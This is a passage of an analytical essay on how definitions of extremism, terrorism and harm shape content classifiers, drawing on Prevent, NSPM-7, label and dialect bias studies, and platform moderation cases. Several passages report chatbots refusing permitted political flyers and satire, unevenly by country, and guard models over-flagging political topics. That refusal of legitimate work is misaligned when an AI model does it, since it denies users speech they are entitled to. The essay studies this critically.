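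Hardly anyone uses VirbiusGuard, which had six downloads in a month, but its test results show how scores can mislead. Its accuracy is 98.2%, against 83.0% for the original Qwen3Guard. The test follows the same strict rule as the training data, so flagging a neutral question about an election counts as correct. Only 37 of the 500 test texts are safe, and both models wrongly flag six of them. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the stricter model was more accurate and no more likely to flag safe texts.

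In China, the state defines which political content counts as harmful. A national standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values". It includes promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, which most countries' rules also cover, along with inciting subversion of state power, damaging the country's image and undermining social stability. Accurate reporting can damage the country's image, and the wording makes no exception for the truth.

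The Chinese document also limits overblocking. A model must refuse at least 95% of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a bank of permitted ones, which must include questions about China's political system and history. This is a sensible precaution that few governments have written down, but it protects little dissent because the provider chooses the permitted questions under the same official rules. A model could pass by explaining how the National People's Congress works while refusing to discuss whether it should have competitors. The standard at least states openly whose values it enforces, and Chinese officials defend such rules by saying that each country may govern AI according to its own laws and values.

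### Distance from the mainstream

Extremism is inherently hard to define because the word implies distance from a political centre, and that centre moves. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, tested how much the wording of a definition matters. They took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, and asked several AI models whether each document met a definition of extremist speech.

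They used three definitions:

- The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid describes extremism in democracies as political expression "not acceptable to the more moderate mainstream of political life". He adds that extremist groups tend to be intolerant, single-minded, uncompromising and willing to use violence.
- The writer J. M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group.
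- The British government's definition of 2024 covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's rights, to replace liberal democracy, or to "intentionally create a permissive environment" for others to do so.

Schmid's opening test would have flagged the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes in their early years, but not after they had won. Many of those campaigners were also single-minded and uncompromising. His references to violence and contempt for democracy narrow the definition considerably, but a model prompted with it isn't told how many of these traits a text must show.

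The choice of model mattered more than the choice of definition. Google's Gemma 4 picked out 195 documents under the British definition, 205 under Schmid's and 301 under Berger's. Under the British definition, an older Qwen model picked out 519 and Meta's Llama 3.3 picked out 587, although Nikolaev and Mattheis judged Llama too inconsistent to rely on. A company that publishes its definition therefore tells the public only part of what its classifier does.

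Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then closely read ten documents per definition that Gemma had selected and a second AI model had confirmed. Five of the ten texts for the British definition contained extremist content, as did three of Schmid's and two of Berger's. One text that the British definition caught argued against extremism and polarisation. Another three of Schmid's were political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world that Mattheis couldn't classify without knowing the local context. This is roughly what one would expect, because Schmid's test depends on knowing where the mainstream lies. Ten texts per definition are too few to rank the definitions. Nikolaev and Mattheis also argue that free speech is not a primary concern in choosing training data, because leaving a document out of a dataset is different from stopping someone from posting it. That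 is reasonable for their purpose, but using the same prompts on a user's private messages would be much riskier.

Some research datasets use even broader categories. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had AI models label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for five kinds of "harmful content", including satire and conspiracy. The description of conspiracy includes content that "rejects mainstream information". Sixty per cent of the posts received at least one label. The researchers acknowledge that satire is often protected expression, and their labels are separate, so a careful user can drop it. But someone could also train a harm classifier on all five.

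Britain has for years applied a definition of extremism to people through Prevent, a programme meant to stop them from becoming terrorists. Since 2015, schools, hospitals and other public bodies have had a legal duty to take part, and their staff can refer anyone who worries them. The 2011 Prevent strategy defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", including democracy, the rule of law and tolerance of different faiths, so speaking against one of these values was enough to count as extremism.

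People on both sides of politics have objected to the results. Counter-terrorism police in south-east England listed the climate group Extinction Rebellion in a guide to extremist ideologies, then withdrew it in January 2020 and admitted a mistake. In 2023 William Shawcross, who reviewed Prevent for a Conservative government, complained that it counted mildly controversial mainstream commentary as right-wing extremism but defined Islamist extremism too narrowly.

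Supporters of Prevent reply that a referral is an offer of help. People can decline the specialist support, called Channel, and only about 17% of the 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025 became Channel cases. For someone with a real interest in violence, an early conversation with a mentor is much better than an arrest.

A focus on ideology can also miss attackers. Schools referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times before he murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. He had admitted taking a knife to school and had looked up school shootings. Prevent closed his case each time, and an official review later found that it had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. A definition based on interest in killing and preparation for it would have fitted him better, and would also have excluded Extinction Rebellion.

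### Three American documents

U.S. security agencies have included political views in their descriptions of threats under presidents of both parties. On 7 February 2022, under President Biden, the Department of Homeland Security issued a public bulletin on the terrorist threat. It named "false or misleading narratives, which sow discord or undermine public trust" in government institutions as one of the main causes, and gave claims about election fraud and COVID-19 as examples.

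The bulletin presents the narratives as feeding a threat, and links the grievances behind them to attacks in 2021. Critics on the right overstated this when they concluded that the department was treating doubts about vaccines and elections as terrorism. The department had good reason to worry, a year after a crowd that believed the election was stolen broke into the Capitol. But good investigative reporters also undermine trust in government. Their only protection is the phrase "false or misleading", and the bulletin leaves open who decides what is false.

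In January 2023, analysts at the FBI's field office in Richmond, Virginia, wrote an internal memo about violent racists' interest in what they called "radical-traditionalist Catholic" ideology. They distinguished its followers from Catholics who simply prefer the Latin Mass, but they also suggested developing sources in traditionalist congregations. The idea came from an investigation of a violent man who had attended such a church. A former agent leaked the memo, and FBI headquarters withdrew it. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the analysts had broken the bureau's standards for analysis, though he found no evidence of malicious intent.

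Defenders of this kind of work can say that investigators ought to ask questions in a place where a dangerous man has been looking for recruits. The analysts went wrong by extending their suspicion from one man to a type of believer. *DOJ plan to target ‘domestic terrorists’ risks chilling speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes a similar shortcut under President Obama, when tax officials gave extra scrutiny to organisations with "Tea Party" or "Patriots" in their names. The officials explained that other groups with similar profiles had broken the rules.

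President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025, soon after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The White House published it as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). The memorandum blames organised campaigns under the banner of "anti-fascism" for a series of attacks and riots. It lists "common threads animating this violent conduct", including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity, support for overthrowing the government, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility to people with traditional views on family, religion and morality.

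*Trump’s NSPM-7 Labels Common Beliefs As Terrorism “Indicators”*, by the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein, presents these as ten signs the government can use to identify suspects. The official text is narrower. The sentence describes what motivates people who commit violence, and the memorandum does not make it an offence to oppose capitalism.

But Klippenstein's inference has some support in the text. Just before the list, the memorandum refers to "common recurrent motivations and indicia", or signs, of the violence. Later it orders the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" of organisations that coordinate such acts, to guide efforts to prevent potential violence. An official who followed both passages could easily start looking for past attackers' motives in other people. The same order also counts trespass, civil disorder and organised doxing (publishing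 someone's personal details) among "politically motivated terrorist acts", together with assault and threats of violence.

Attorney General Pam Bondi gave instructions for carrying this out in a memo of 4 December 2025 (Council on Foundations, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence (NSPM-7)*). According to FIRE, she repeated much of the list of beliefs, told agencies to search their files for information on the anti-fascist movement antifa, and set up cash rewards for tips leading to the arrest of leaders.

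Critics disagree about how much the memorandum changed. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) harshly criticizes it but stresses that it creates no new powers or crimes, and that American law has no system for designating domestic terrorist groups. The New American's *Trump Expands Federal Powers Under “Domestic Terrorism” Directive* attacks it from the right, arguing that the listed views are opinions, not crimes. In On Point's radio interview *Who's a 'domestic terrorist' in Donald Trump's America?*, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice objects to the choice of examples. The memorandum leaves out the attack on the Capitol and the shootings of Democratic lawmakers, although a neutral list of what attackers believe would have had to take both into account.

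By October 2026, critics were citing people who had been investigated or prosecuted, as well as the wording of the definitions. *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026) alleges that the Department of Homeland Security has investigated people for handing out leaflets about basic rights and texting about the whereabouts of immigration officers. Faiza Patel describes a protest at an immigration facility in Prairieland, Texas, where one man shot and wounded an officer. Prosecutors later added terrorism charges, and by her account the jury convicted both the gunman and protesters who had only been noisy and obnoxious. The shooting was a serious crime under any definition, but Patel objects to how broadly the terrorism label was applied beyond it.

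### From a definition to a watchlist

A definition like this does more damage if officials can use it to put people on a list. The FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps the federal terrorist watchlist, which contained about 1.1 million people when Trump returned to office. In *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7*, Klippenstein reports that fewer than 6,000 of them were US citizens or permanent residents, according to government documents. The criteria are secret, so outsiders can't check whether a "common thread" counts towards a listing.

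An unnamed intelligence official told Klippenstein that before NSPM-7 the government needed evidence of a past or imminent crime to list an American dissenter, and that the FBI would now have to work out rules for a new category of people. Other unnamed sources in Klippenstein's *Senator Warns of Trump's Secret Watchlist for Americans* expect the domestic terrorism list to double. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that a senior administration official has denied that secret watchlists of Americans are in use. FBI director Kash Patel said "We're expanding the watchlist" in March 2025, six months before the memorandum, so his remark is not evidence of what the memorandum did.

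The FBI's own budget request, quoted in The New American's *FBI Budget Proposal Advances Pre-crime Domestic Counterterrorism Framework*, is better evidence. It confirms that the bureau has set up an NSPM-7 centre with staff from ten agencies to "proactively identify networks" and prosecute domestic terrorists. The public hasn't seen the criteria that determine whether this work is based on beliefs or on crimes.

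### Does ideology predict violence?

The best argument for including ideology is that it is informative. Terrorism is by definition political, as Faiza Patel points out, so an investigator who ignores motive can't tell whether an arson was terrorism. Ideology can also suggest likely targets. FIRE concedes that some political symbols are linked to violent extremism and that police are right to identify those links.

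Research gives this argument some support. In 2022 the psychologist Katarzyna Jasko and colleagues compared Americans already involved in political extremism, many of them through crimes. About a third of the left-wing extremists had been violent, versus about 60% of the right-wing and Islamist ones. Ideology helped predict violence, but among people who had already been radicalised, so the finding gives no reason to scan the general public for any of these beliefs.

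Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 100 people will commit a political attack, and 80 of them share a belief that 10 million adults hold. Someone who holds the belief is eight times as likely as the average adult to commit an attack, but only one believer in 125,000 will do so.

Counts of past attacks have the same limitation. Common Dreams cites a National Institute of Justice study that attributed 520 deaths since 1990 to right-wing attacks, and 78 deaths in 42 attacks to the far left. These figures are a fair objection to a strategy aimed only at the left. But they would be a poor reason to put conservatives on a list, just as the 42 far-left attacks are weak evidence about the millions of Americans who dislike capitalism.

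Ideology is most useful late in an investigation. Once someone has bought a weapon or threatened a named person, their beliefs may help explain what they are planning. If the definition lets investigators open a case based on beliefs alone, nearly everyone they investigate will be harmless.

### When a chatbot hears a strange belief

Companies that look for psychosis can't ignore beliefs altogether, since delusions are beliefs. OpenAI's estimates, applied to ChatGPT's size in October 2025, imply that roughly 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that they could change as it refined its methods.

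Under the company's rules, updated that month, its models should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to mental or emotional distress. Without the link to distress, the rule would cover every user with a badly supported theory about a central bank. One of OpenAI's examples, a user who thinks that a craft over the house is stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones, is fairly clear. A user who thinks that strangers are reading his messages is a harder case, because OpenAI's reviewers do read conversations that its systems have flagged.

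Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also published instructions in 2025 that named mania, psychosis, dissociation and loss of attachment with reality. The company told Claude not to reinforce beliefs linked to these conditions, and to share its concerns openly and suggest professional help. Both companies had good reason to act, since a chatbot that agrees with a delusion can make it worse.

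Neither company's wording sets the standard a psychiatrist would use. The main American diagnostic manual describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. To diagnose schizophrenia, a doctor also needs at least two kinds of symptoms lasting a month or so, a decline in functioning, and signs of illness for six months, while a chatbot may see only forty minutes of typing. For mania, it can look for signs that depend less on the user's beliefs, such as racing thoughts or several nights without sleep, but a campaign volunteer may have both in the last week before an election.

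A broad definition of harm is tolerable when a flag leads only to a gentler reply or a helpline number. It becomes dangerous when someone uses the same flag to decide whom to report, because the flag isn't precise enough for that decision.

### How a category grows

A definition can widen without anyone intending it. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described "concept creep", the tendency of psychology's ideas about harm to expand over decades. He found that the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had expanded outward to new kinds of behaviour, as when bullying came to include messages sent online, and downward to milder cases. NSPM-7 stretches "terrorism" in both directions, outward to doxing and downward to trespass.

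Haslam doesn't treat all of this growth as a mistake. The older idea of abuse left out neglect, and children suffered as a result. His original evidence is also limited, because he chose six concepts that had expanded and traced their history, which can't show how often concepts stay the same or shrink. Anyone reviewing a taxonomy can still use his account to ask whether each revision added a new kind of harm or only accepted weaker examples of an old one.

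David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found a much faster effect in 2018. In their first experiment, people looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at 50% for some participants and fell from 50% to 6% for the others. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

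The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it, or asked and paid them to be consistent. It also appeared in judgments with more at stake. When threatening faces became rare, participants started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the harmless ones. When blue dots became more common, by contrast, participants became stricter about what counted as blue.

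A reviewer who reads flagged messages all day is in a similar position. If a company gets better at removing real threats, the reviewer sees fewer of them and may begin to treat angry jokes as threats without noticing the change. But the experiments lasted minutes or hours and used mostly simple material, and the participants were not trained moderators with a rulebook. Feedback also seems to matter. Wanyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues reported in 2021 that people told after each judgment whether they were right showed the opposite tendency and missed more of the rare items. Moderators seldom find out whether a user was really dangerous, so they are probably closer to the situation in the original experiment.

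A model whose weights don't change doesn't show this effect, because it gives the same text the same score in January and June. The wider definition reaches the model through the people who label its next batch of training data or rewrite its instructions. One easy precaution is to mix old examples with agreed answers into every reviewer's queue and check whether the decisions on them shift.

### Trying the remedies on one message

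Suppose someone posts: "This government has no right to our obedience any more. If they come for my neighbours on Monday we'll be standing in the road, and they had better be ready." The writer could be talking about an immigration raid, a gun confiscation or an eviction. VirbiusGuard's rule would flag the post just for mentioning politics, and Schmid's opening test might flag it for being far from the mainstream. Several existing safeguards would treat it more carefully.

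Under the American psychiatric manual, political, religious or sexual deviance, and conflicts mainly between an individual and society, are not mental disorders unless they result from a dysfunction in the individual. The post contains no sign of dysfunction, so its author does not have a mental disorder under this rule. The word "unless" is a weakness, because the Soviet specialists would have answered that the "delusion of reformism" was the dysfunction. The rule protects dissenters only if a doctor has to find evidence of illness other than the opinion itself.

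For violence, a taxonomy could likewise require that a person state an intention to injure somebody, or take a step towards doing so, before any flag leads to a referral. Standing in a road injures nobody, and "had better be ready" could mean ready for a fight or for a long sit-in. A reviewer could look for a weapon or a plan in the surrounding messages, and would drop the case if there was none. The requirement has to be limited to serious harm, however. If trespass and civil disorder are enough, as they are in NSPM-7, people sitting in a road would meet it.

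American courts apply a stricter test before the state can punish people for urging others to break the law. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, had spoken at a rally of possible "revengeance" against the government. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The post would probably be protected, because its author seems to be announcing a protest rather than urging an attack, and Monday may be days away. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court also protected an anti-war demonstrator who had said that the crowd would take the street "later", though, unlike the post, he had named no day.

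The Brandenburg test is awkward for a harm classifier in two ways. First, it refers to lawless action, which includes peacefully blocking traffic, so a company that copied it word for word could flag a call to sit down in the road right now. Second, it covers only inciting other people, so it would miss a man who privately asks a chatbot how to get past the guards at a parliament, even though a violence classifier most needs to find people like him. The test suits a rule on removing public posts much better than one on detecting attackers.

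The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the United Nations human rights office adopted in 2012, gives more guidance on how to read a text. It was written for incitement to national, racial or religious hatred, and it lists six factors to consider: the context, the speaker, the intent, the content and form, the reach of the speech, and the likelihood of harm. Applying them to the post about Monday could give completely different results depending on who wrote it. A retired teacher with 40 followers and a history of sit-ins is a poor candidate for referral, but a militia leader with 40,000 followers who posts the same words deserves a close look if his last such post brought armed men to a courthouse.

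A classifier that sees only the text can assess the content and guess at the intent, but the other Rabat factors require account history and local knowledge. This is a reason to have the model select cases and a person decide them. The drawback is that the reviewer needs to read more of an innocent user's messages to decide fairly. The Rabat factors also don't produce a score, and two honest reviewers could weigh them differently.

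Many institutions prefer a simpler safeguard, a sentence that exempts lawful speech. FIRE reports that Bondi's memo has one, a footnote that bars any investigation "based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment". The word "solely" still allows many investigations, such as one into a protester who holds disfavored opinions and has committed a minor trespass.

The larger problem is that the agents who apply the footnote's exemption work for Bondi, so it is no safeguard if she is wrong about which speech is protected. In the same memo she treated doxing as domestic terrorism, though FIRE argues that publishing true information about officials is usually protected. When a developer released ICEBlock, an app for sharing the locations of immigration officers, she declared that it was "not protected speech" and warned that he had "better watch out". A judge could overrule her later,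 but by then the developer would already have been under investigation.

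## Training labels, word cues and the removal of political speech

A company can define threats carefully and still end up with a classifier that flags angry voters, because a conventional classifier is trained only on examples that people have labeled using the definition. The model learns whatever separates the examples marked harmful from the rest. If the word "regime" separates them well enough, the model can rely on that word.

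*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of such a shortcut: the people who write the comments, the people who label them, and the method for choosing which comments to label.

### When a word stands in for the harm

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, found this shortcut in one of its own models. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled comments as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early models trained on these labels gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In another example, from Jigsaw's slides, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today"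 a toxicity score of 0.82.

The data held too few ordinary uses of the word "gay" for the model to learn to tell them from toxic ones. The definition wasn't at fault, and the labels may not have been either. The word appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate held throughout, about 58% of comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), so a model that looked at nothing else would have been right more often than not to guess "toxic" when the word appeared.

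The same could happen to "traitor", "martyr" or the name of a party, but it doesn't happen to every contested word, so each term has to be counted. "Feminist" was no more common in the toxic comments than in the whole collection, and "atheist" was slightly less common. Dixon and colleagues tested 51 identity terms and no political slogans, so their study shows how the shortcut forms but not which political words it affects.

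How researchers collect examples can make the imbalance worse. Abuse is rare, so they often search for posts likely to contain it. One widely used Twitter dataset started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech, and annotators labelled 83% of its 24,783 tweets hateful or offensive. A team that searches for "hang" and "traitor" to build a dataset on political violence will likewise find many threats and few harmless uses of those words.

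### Dialect as a cue

A classifier can also learn to treat a dialect as a sign of harm. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied that Twitter dataset and another of about 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and trained a classifier on each dataset. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they examined.

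Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that a classifier could score well by calling nearly all of them offensive. Among tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, the second classifier passed 30.5% of those in White-aligned English as fine, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English, so even a company that cared only about catching abuse would have had a reason to fix it.

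This matters for dissent because Twitter was an important place for Black activism, as Sap and colleagues point out. A classifier could flag a protester's post about the police just because it was written in African American English.

The researchers tested how much the labelling contributed by having workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate 1,351 tweets. When rating tweets in African American English, workers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. That fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The drop may partly reflect workers trying not to look prejudiced. The researchers did not retrain a classifier on the new answers, so the experiment measures only a change in the labels.

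### The annotators' own politics

Annotators also disagree because of their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their politics and attitudes. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators.

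The largest political difference was over posts with anti-Black content. In the first study, more conservative annotators tended to rate these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Conservatives found swearing somewhat more offensive, with a correlation of 0.17. The political difference in ratings of African American English was barely detectable in the first study and clearer in the second, where conservatives rated posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist. Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the dialect.

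Annotators' political views affect which posts a dataset labels as harmful, not just how many. A conservative team might pass a racist joke and flag a protest chant that contains swearing, and a liberal team might do the reverse. When labels are decided by majority vote, the "correct" answer depends on the mix of people hired. Some research teams picked annotators for their liberal views, presumably because they expected them to notice more hate speech. That is defensible for finding racism but risky for deciding which political insults are acceptable.

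The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated somewhat more with the ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with the others' ratings (0.17). This is weak evidence about Perspective, because the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers call this comparison a pilot. The two rating studies are fairly strong evidence that annotators' beliefs affect labels.

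### The same faults in newer models

Classifiers still relied on word cues after language models improved. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a standard language model released in 2019, on 20,000 reader comments from news sites and tested it on another 4,000. It was 94% accurate, but a model that flagged nothing would have reached 92%, because only 316 of the test comments were toxic. RoBERTa caught 196 of these and also flagged 118 harmless comments.

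Dhara and Sheth describe the wrongly flagged comments as political or emotional remarks that contained no harassment. One example is a jeer that Hillary Clinton "sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". Using a method that estimates how much each word adds to a score, they found that false alarms often depended on a single charged word. The missed comments tended to be indirect or rhetorical. Dhara and Sheth don't count how many of the 118 were political or compare parties, so their study shows how these errors arise but not whether they affect one side more than another.

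Many companies now give the rules to a large language model and ask it to judge each post. This avoids some labelling problems, but the model's instructions can carry a political slant. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they chose 400 personas with extreme answers and had the model moderate posts and memes as each of them.

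Adding a persona hardly changed accuracy on general hate speech. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the persona did affect how readily a model flagged posts. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 31.5% of posts hateful when it played right-wing authoritarians and 36.7% when it played left-wing libertarians.

The difference was larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset's annotators had labelled hateful. With left-wing personas, Llama-3.1-70B caught 70% of the posts attacking liberals and 56% of those attacking Republicans. With right-wing personas, it caught 51% and 68%, respectively. A smaller Llama model instead flagged more attacks on every group when given left-wing personas. Because the set contained only hateful posts, the experiment can show which attacks a partisan moderator would miss, but not which lawful posts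 it would wrongly remove. Few companies would tell a moderator to be an extremist, either. Still, an operator who tested only overall accuracy could change the model's politics without noticing.

Guard models also react to political material. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences that four filters for training data had let through. When Qwen3Guard called one of them unsafe, it gave "Politically Sensitive Topics" as the category 22.8% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many of the verdicts were wrong. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) offers better evidence about causes, although it measured chatbot refusals. When the researchers erased the concept "political", refusals by one small Llama model fell by nearly 50 percentage points. Another small model, OLMo 7B, changed much less, so training a language model doesn't inevitably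 produce this sensitivity.

Guard models can also miss harmful requests in languages they were poorly trained on. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran 669,280 requests for misinformation through several guard models. One flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, while rates in other languages often exceeded 30 to 50%. A community whose language is rare in the training data may therefore get both more false alarms and less protection from real abuse.

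### Chatbots that decline to criticise a king

The clearest recent evidence of uneven treatment comes from what chatbots refuse to write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Other questions asked for opinions or for material about violence. The researchers repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 answers in all.

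On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but the rates varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16% respectively, Gemini 3 Pro 30% and 1%, and GPT-5.2 24% and 23%. Grok 4 Fast refused none. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the figures may not describe what people use now.

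The design comes close to a matched-pair test, since only the target changes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes said that it didn't target any political leader. The models refused requests to justify or satirise violence at similar rates, 94% for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones, so greater concern about violence can't explain the difference in the flyer results.

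The models may have refused out of concern for the user's safety. The request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, and someone in Thailand can go to prison for a flyer against the king. Several models mentioned this danger, and they refused flyers more often than limericks. But the Board sent its requests in English from an Australian internet address, and the caution doesn't help a person in Brisbane who wants to protest outside the Thai embassy. The Board also stresses that the reasons a model gives for its own behaviour are unreliable.

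The Board could not establish the cause, which might be the training data, the later tuning or a deliberate restriction. Taiwan is a free society but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which suggests that some models had learned to treat the subject as sensitive whatever the local law allowed. Research on training data makes this plausible. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, which found that American models can absorb government influence from text in other languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it generally isn't considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the chatbots.

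These tests are relevant because platforms increasingly use the same models as moderators, although the tests did not involve a harm classifier and a refusal is much less serious than a police report. A model that treats criticism of Xi as more sensitive than criticism of Trump may do the same when it scores users' posts, though the Board didn't test that.

### What happened on the platforms

Laboratory tests can change the politics of a post and hold everything else constant. Outside the laboratory, showing that a platform removed lawful posts is much easier than showing that it treated one side worse, which requires comparing similar harmless posts from both sides.

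In September 2022, BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, published a review that Meta had commissioned of its own conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR had access to internal data and found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected possible violations in Arabic at a significantly higher rate.

BSR traced much of the difference to ordinary engineering and staffing. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it missed more Hebrew posts that broke the rules. Some posts in Palestinian Arabic went to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, because the US sanctions list it was using included an armed group called the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias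 but several cases of unintentional bias. Outsiders can't check the calculations because much of the data remains private, but the review can support a finding of unequal treatment because it covered errors in both languages.

In December 2023 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a larger collection of examples. It had asked people on social media, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to send evidence of censorship on Instagram and Facebook. It examined 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries and judged that 1,049 involved peaceful content supporting Palestinians; the other involved content supporting Israel.

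That ratio is weak evidence of bias, because the reports came only from people who had heard of the appeal, felt wronged and decided to respond. Human Rights Watch cautioned that the ratio did not necessarily reflect censorship overall. But the collection does show that peaceful posts were removed many times in many countries, so a few isolated mistakes are an unlikely explanation.

Such errors have led YouTube to remove footage of the Syrian war. In 2017, after the Islamic State group had used the site for recruitment, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos faster. It soon removed thousands of videos that Syrian activists and monitoring groups had posted to document attacks on civilians. A recruitment film and a record of a war crime can show the same flags, weapons and bodies, so a model that relies on those images can't separate the videos by purpose. YouTube restored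 some of the material and admitted that it sometimes made the wrong decision.

In the month that YouTube's removal of Syrian videos drew attention, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, based largely on execution videos from social media. The Syrian removals don't prove that YouTube was biased against the opposition, because nobody has published a comparison with similar footage from the government's side, and the same system also removed a good deal of real propaganda.

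Sometimes a company writes the word cue into its rules. "Shaheed" is an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for victims of crime and people who die in accidents, and as a personal name. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and removed more content for this word than for any other single word or phrase on its platforms. A news report or a neutral discussion of a dead militant could break the rule by using the word.

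In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban. It suggested removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one, or a reference to a designated attack. Meta agreed that these signs would catch the most harmful posts and changed the policy that year. The Board did not measure how many of the earlier removals were wrong. But the ban mainly affected people who write in Arabic or other languages that use the word, so its effect was unequal even if reviewers applied it perfectly.

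Other Board rulings concern single phrases. Meta removed a post with an Iranian protest slogan that literally calls for death to the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Board restored it because Iranians commonly use the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei". The Board also restored a video of Colombian protesters whose chant against their president contained a word on Meta's list of slurs. In other cases it found that Meta had wrongly left posts up, including posts supporting the 2024 anti-immigrant riots in Britain. Because the Board chooses its cases, its rulings are better evidence of how mistakes happen than of how often they happen.

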